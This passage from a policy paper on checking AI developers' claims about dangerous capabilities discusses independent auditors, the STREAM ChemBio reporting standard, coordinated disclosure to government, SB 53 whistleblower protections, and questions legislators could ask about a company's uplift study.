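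Illinois' law resembles the system that failed in Gujarat, since the developer chooses and pays its auditor. Banning fees that depend on the result doesn't solve the problem, because the auditor still wants to be hired again. Illinois could improve the law fairly easily by assigning the auditors itself and collecting their fees from large developers, which it already plans to charge for the cost of administering the act.

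Back-checks might work even better for AI than for factory chimneys, because a second team can run the same questions on the same version of a model, while a chimney's emissions change from day to day. If an auditor falsifies five of 50 test results and another team repeats ten at random, the chance that it will repeat at least one of the false ones is about 69%. An auditor who expects this has a strong reason to be honest. Repeating a laboratory trial with 153 people would cost far more, but a second team could regrade a random sample of the answers or recordings.

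Random assignment will be harder because there are few frontier developers and few evaluators who understand their models, and many of those evaluators have already worked for one of the developers. Once the state excludes everyone with a conflict of interest, only one qualified firm might be left to assign.

Gujarat's auditors also measured known pollutants against legal limits, whereas AI developers mostly set their own capability thresholds, and experts disagree about which tests show that a model could help someone make a weapon. Even an honest auditor will report the wrong level of danger if the test is bad. Gujarat's regulator could also close a plant that polluted too much, which gave owners a reason to respond to accurate readings. American states can so far mostly impose only small fines on developers.

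The Gujarat factories all wanted low pollution readings, whereas an AI company may want its risks to look high or low depending on the audience. The case for copying Gujarat's audit rules still holds, because an auditor whom the company neither chooses nor pays has less reason to give it the result it wants.

### A standard for reporting biological and chemical tests

Outsiders can't judge a test if the developer describes it in two sentences. McCaslin and colleagues (2025) proposed a remedy in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard they developed with advice from 23 experts in government, universities, campaign groups and AI companies. It sets out what a developer should publish about its biological and chemical tests, including:

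- which threat a test concerns and why the test is relevant to it
- how the testers wrote and graded the questions
- which version of the model they used, and how hard they tried to get its best performance
- how the model scored, and how uncertain the score is
- how people performed on the same test, and who those people were
- what the company concluded from the results.

If a report on Gryphon's study had followed this standard, senators would have learned how often Claude was right and whether specialists had answered the same questions. The study would still have lacked a comparison group, because McCaslin and her colleagues wrote the first version of the standard for benchmarks, which score a model's own answers. Trials that measure uplift also need rules for recruiting participants and assigning them to groups.

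STREAM is voluntary, and the developer still pays for the test and writes the report. A company could follow every item and still choose an unrepresentative test. But the standard makes omissions easy to spot. A legislator's aide with no training in biology can check whether a system card includes a human comparison, and a state could make the list a legal requirement much more easily than it could write its own tests.

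### Telling the government before the public

When security researchers find a flaw in software, they often tell the maker first and publish only after the maker has had time to fix it. Coordinated disclosure of dangerous AI capabilities would follow the same principle. Whoever discovered the capability, usually the developer, would report it privately to a central government office. That office would check the report and alert the agencies and companies that could prepare.

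Suppose a developer finds, before release, that its model can break into the control systems of water plants. It would send the evidence to the central office, which might ask government testers to confirm it and then warn the plants and their software suppliers. The developer could delay the release or limit who could use the model while the plants and suppliers fixed the flaws. If the model instead made it easier to design a virus, defenders might need years to improve vaccines and screening, so a delay of a few weeks would achieve much less.

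Taxpayers would pay for the office. Its main benefit to legislators would be a dated record of what companies had reported. If a chief executive told a committee that his model had a frightening new ability, committee members could ask the office when it learned of the ability and whether the office's experts agreed. A company that had reported nothing to the office would have to explain why it had told Congress first.

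The system would work badly unless the government clearly defined "dangerous capability". Otherwise, companies that feared a fine might report everything, making the useful reports hard to find, while those that feared bad publicity might report nothing. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the largest models to report safety test results, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. State incident reports are a poor substitute because most come after someone has been harmed.

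### Protection for employees who speak

Employees can tell outsiders about a study their company never mentioned. According to a California State Assembly analysis, current and former OpenAI employees published an open letter in June 2024 complaining that AI companies had only weak obligations to share what they knew about risks. In response, California passed SB 53, which protects some of the people who report such risks.

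SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial catastrophic danger, or about a violation of the law. If an employee shows that her report probably contributed to her punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway. She can ask a court to block the punishment while the case continues, and the company may have to pay her legal fees.

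Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for complaints and send monthly updates on how they are handling each one. Illinois has similar rules. California's attorney general can forward an employee's report to the legislature, but the public has no right to see it.

But SB 53 doesn't list state legislators among the people an employee may tell, and it is unclear whether a member of Congress is a "federal authority". California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place, protects people who testify at a public body's hearing, but only if they reasonably believe that someone has broken a law. An engineer who told a committee that her company had exaggerated a study might be protected, because the exaggeration could violate SB 53, but she would have less protection if she described an experiment that was frightening and legal.

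Legislators removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower protections, according to the California Legislature's analysis, so the bill would not protect someone at a firm like Gryphon who thought a client had misrepresented her results to Congress. A committee could subpoena her, which would at least legally require her to answer.

### Questions for a company with its own study

Suppose a chief executive tells a committee that beginners who used his company's new model were twice as likely to complete a harmless laboratory task that resembles part of making a virus. The committee could send him the questions below a week in advance, so he can't reply that someone else at the company knows the answer.

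1. *Who paid for the study, and could the researchers publish it without your permission?* The contract would settle this, even with the price removed. If the company had a veto, the committee should ask whether it ever used it.

2. *Which other studies of this danger have you started or paid for in the past two years?* The company should provide a complete list with dates, including the studies it abandoned. An auditor or embedded evaluator could confirm that nothing is missing.

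3. *Which model did the participants use, and could a customer get the same help?* The company should name the version and the safeguards it had switched off. It should also report how often testers got the same help from the public version, including after determined attempts to get around its safeguards.

4. *What could the comparison group use?* The written instructions for both groups would settle this. If the comparison group couldn't use textbooks or an older AI model, the study may have overstated what the new model adds.

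5. *How many people succeeded in each group?* If the answer is 12 out of 60 with the model and six out of 60 without it, "twice as likely" is accurate but very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.8 to 5, so the model might have made no difference.

6. *What was your main measure of success, and when did you choose it?* A dated plan from before the first participant started would settle this. Without one, the committee should ask for the results on every task the researchers measured.

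7. *Who outside your company has analysed the raw data?* The best answer names someone the company didn't choose or pay, whom the committee can question. If the data are too dangerous to publish, the company could let a government institute repeat the analysis and report whether it got the same result.

8. *What have you told the European Commission about this model's biological risks?* The company should hand over the document itself, in a closed session if necessary. Members can then compare it with the testimony.

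9. *What result would have led you to tell us that the model gave beginners little help?* The company should be able to produce a figure that it wrote down before the study began. If it can't, the committee has no way to tell whether the chief executive would have given the same warning whatever the researchers had found.
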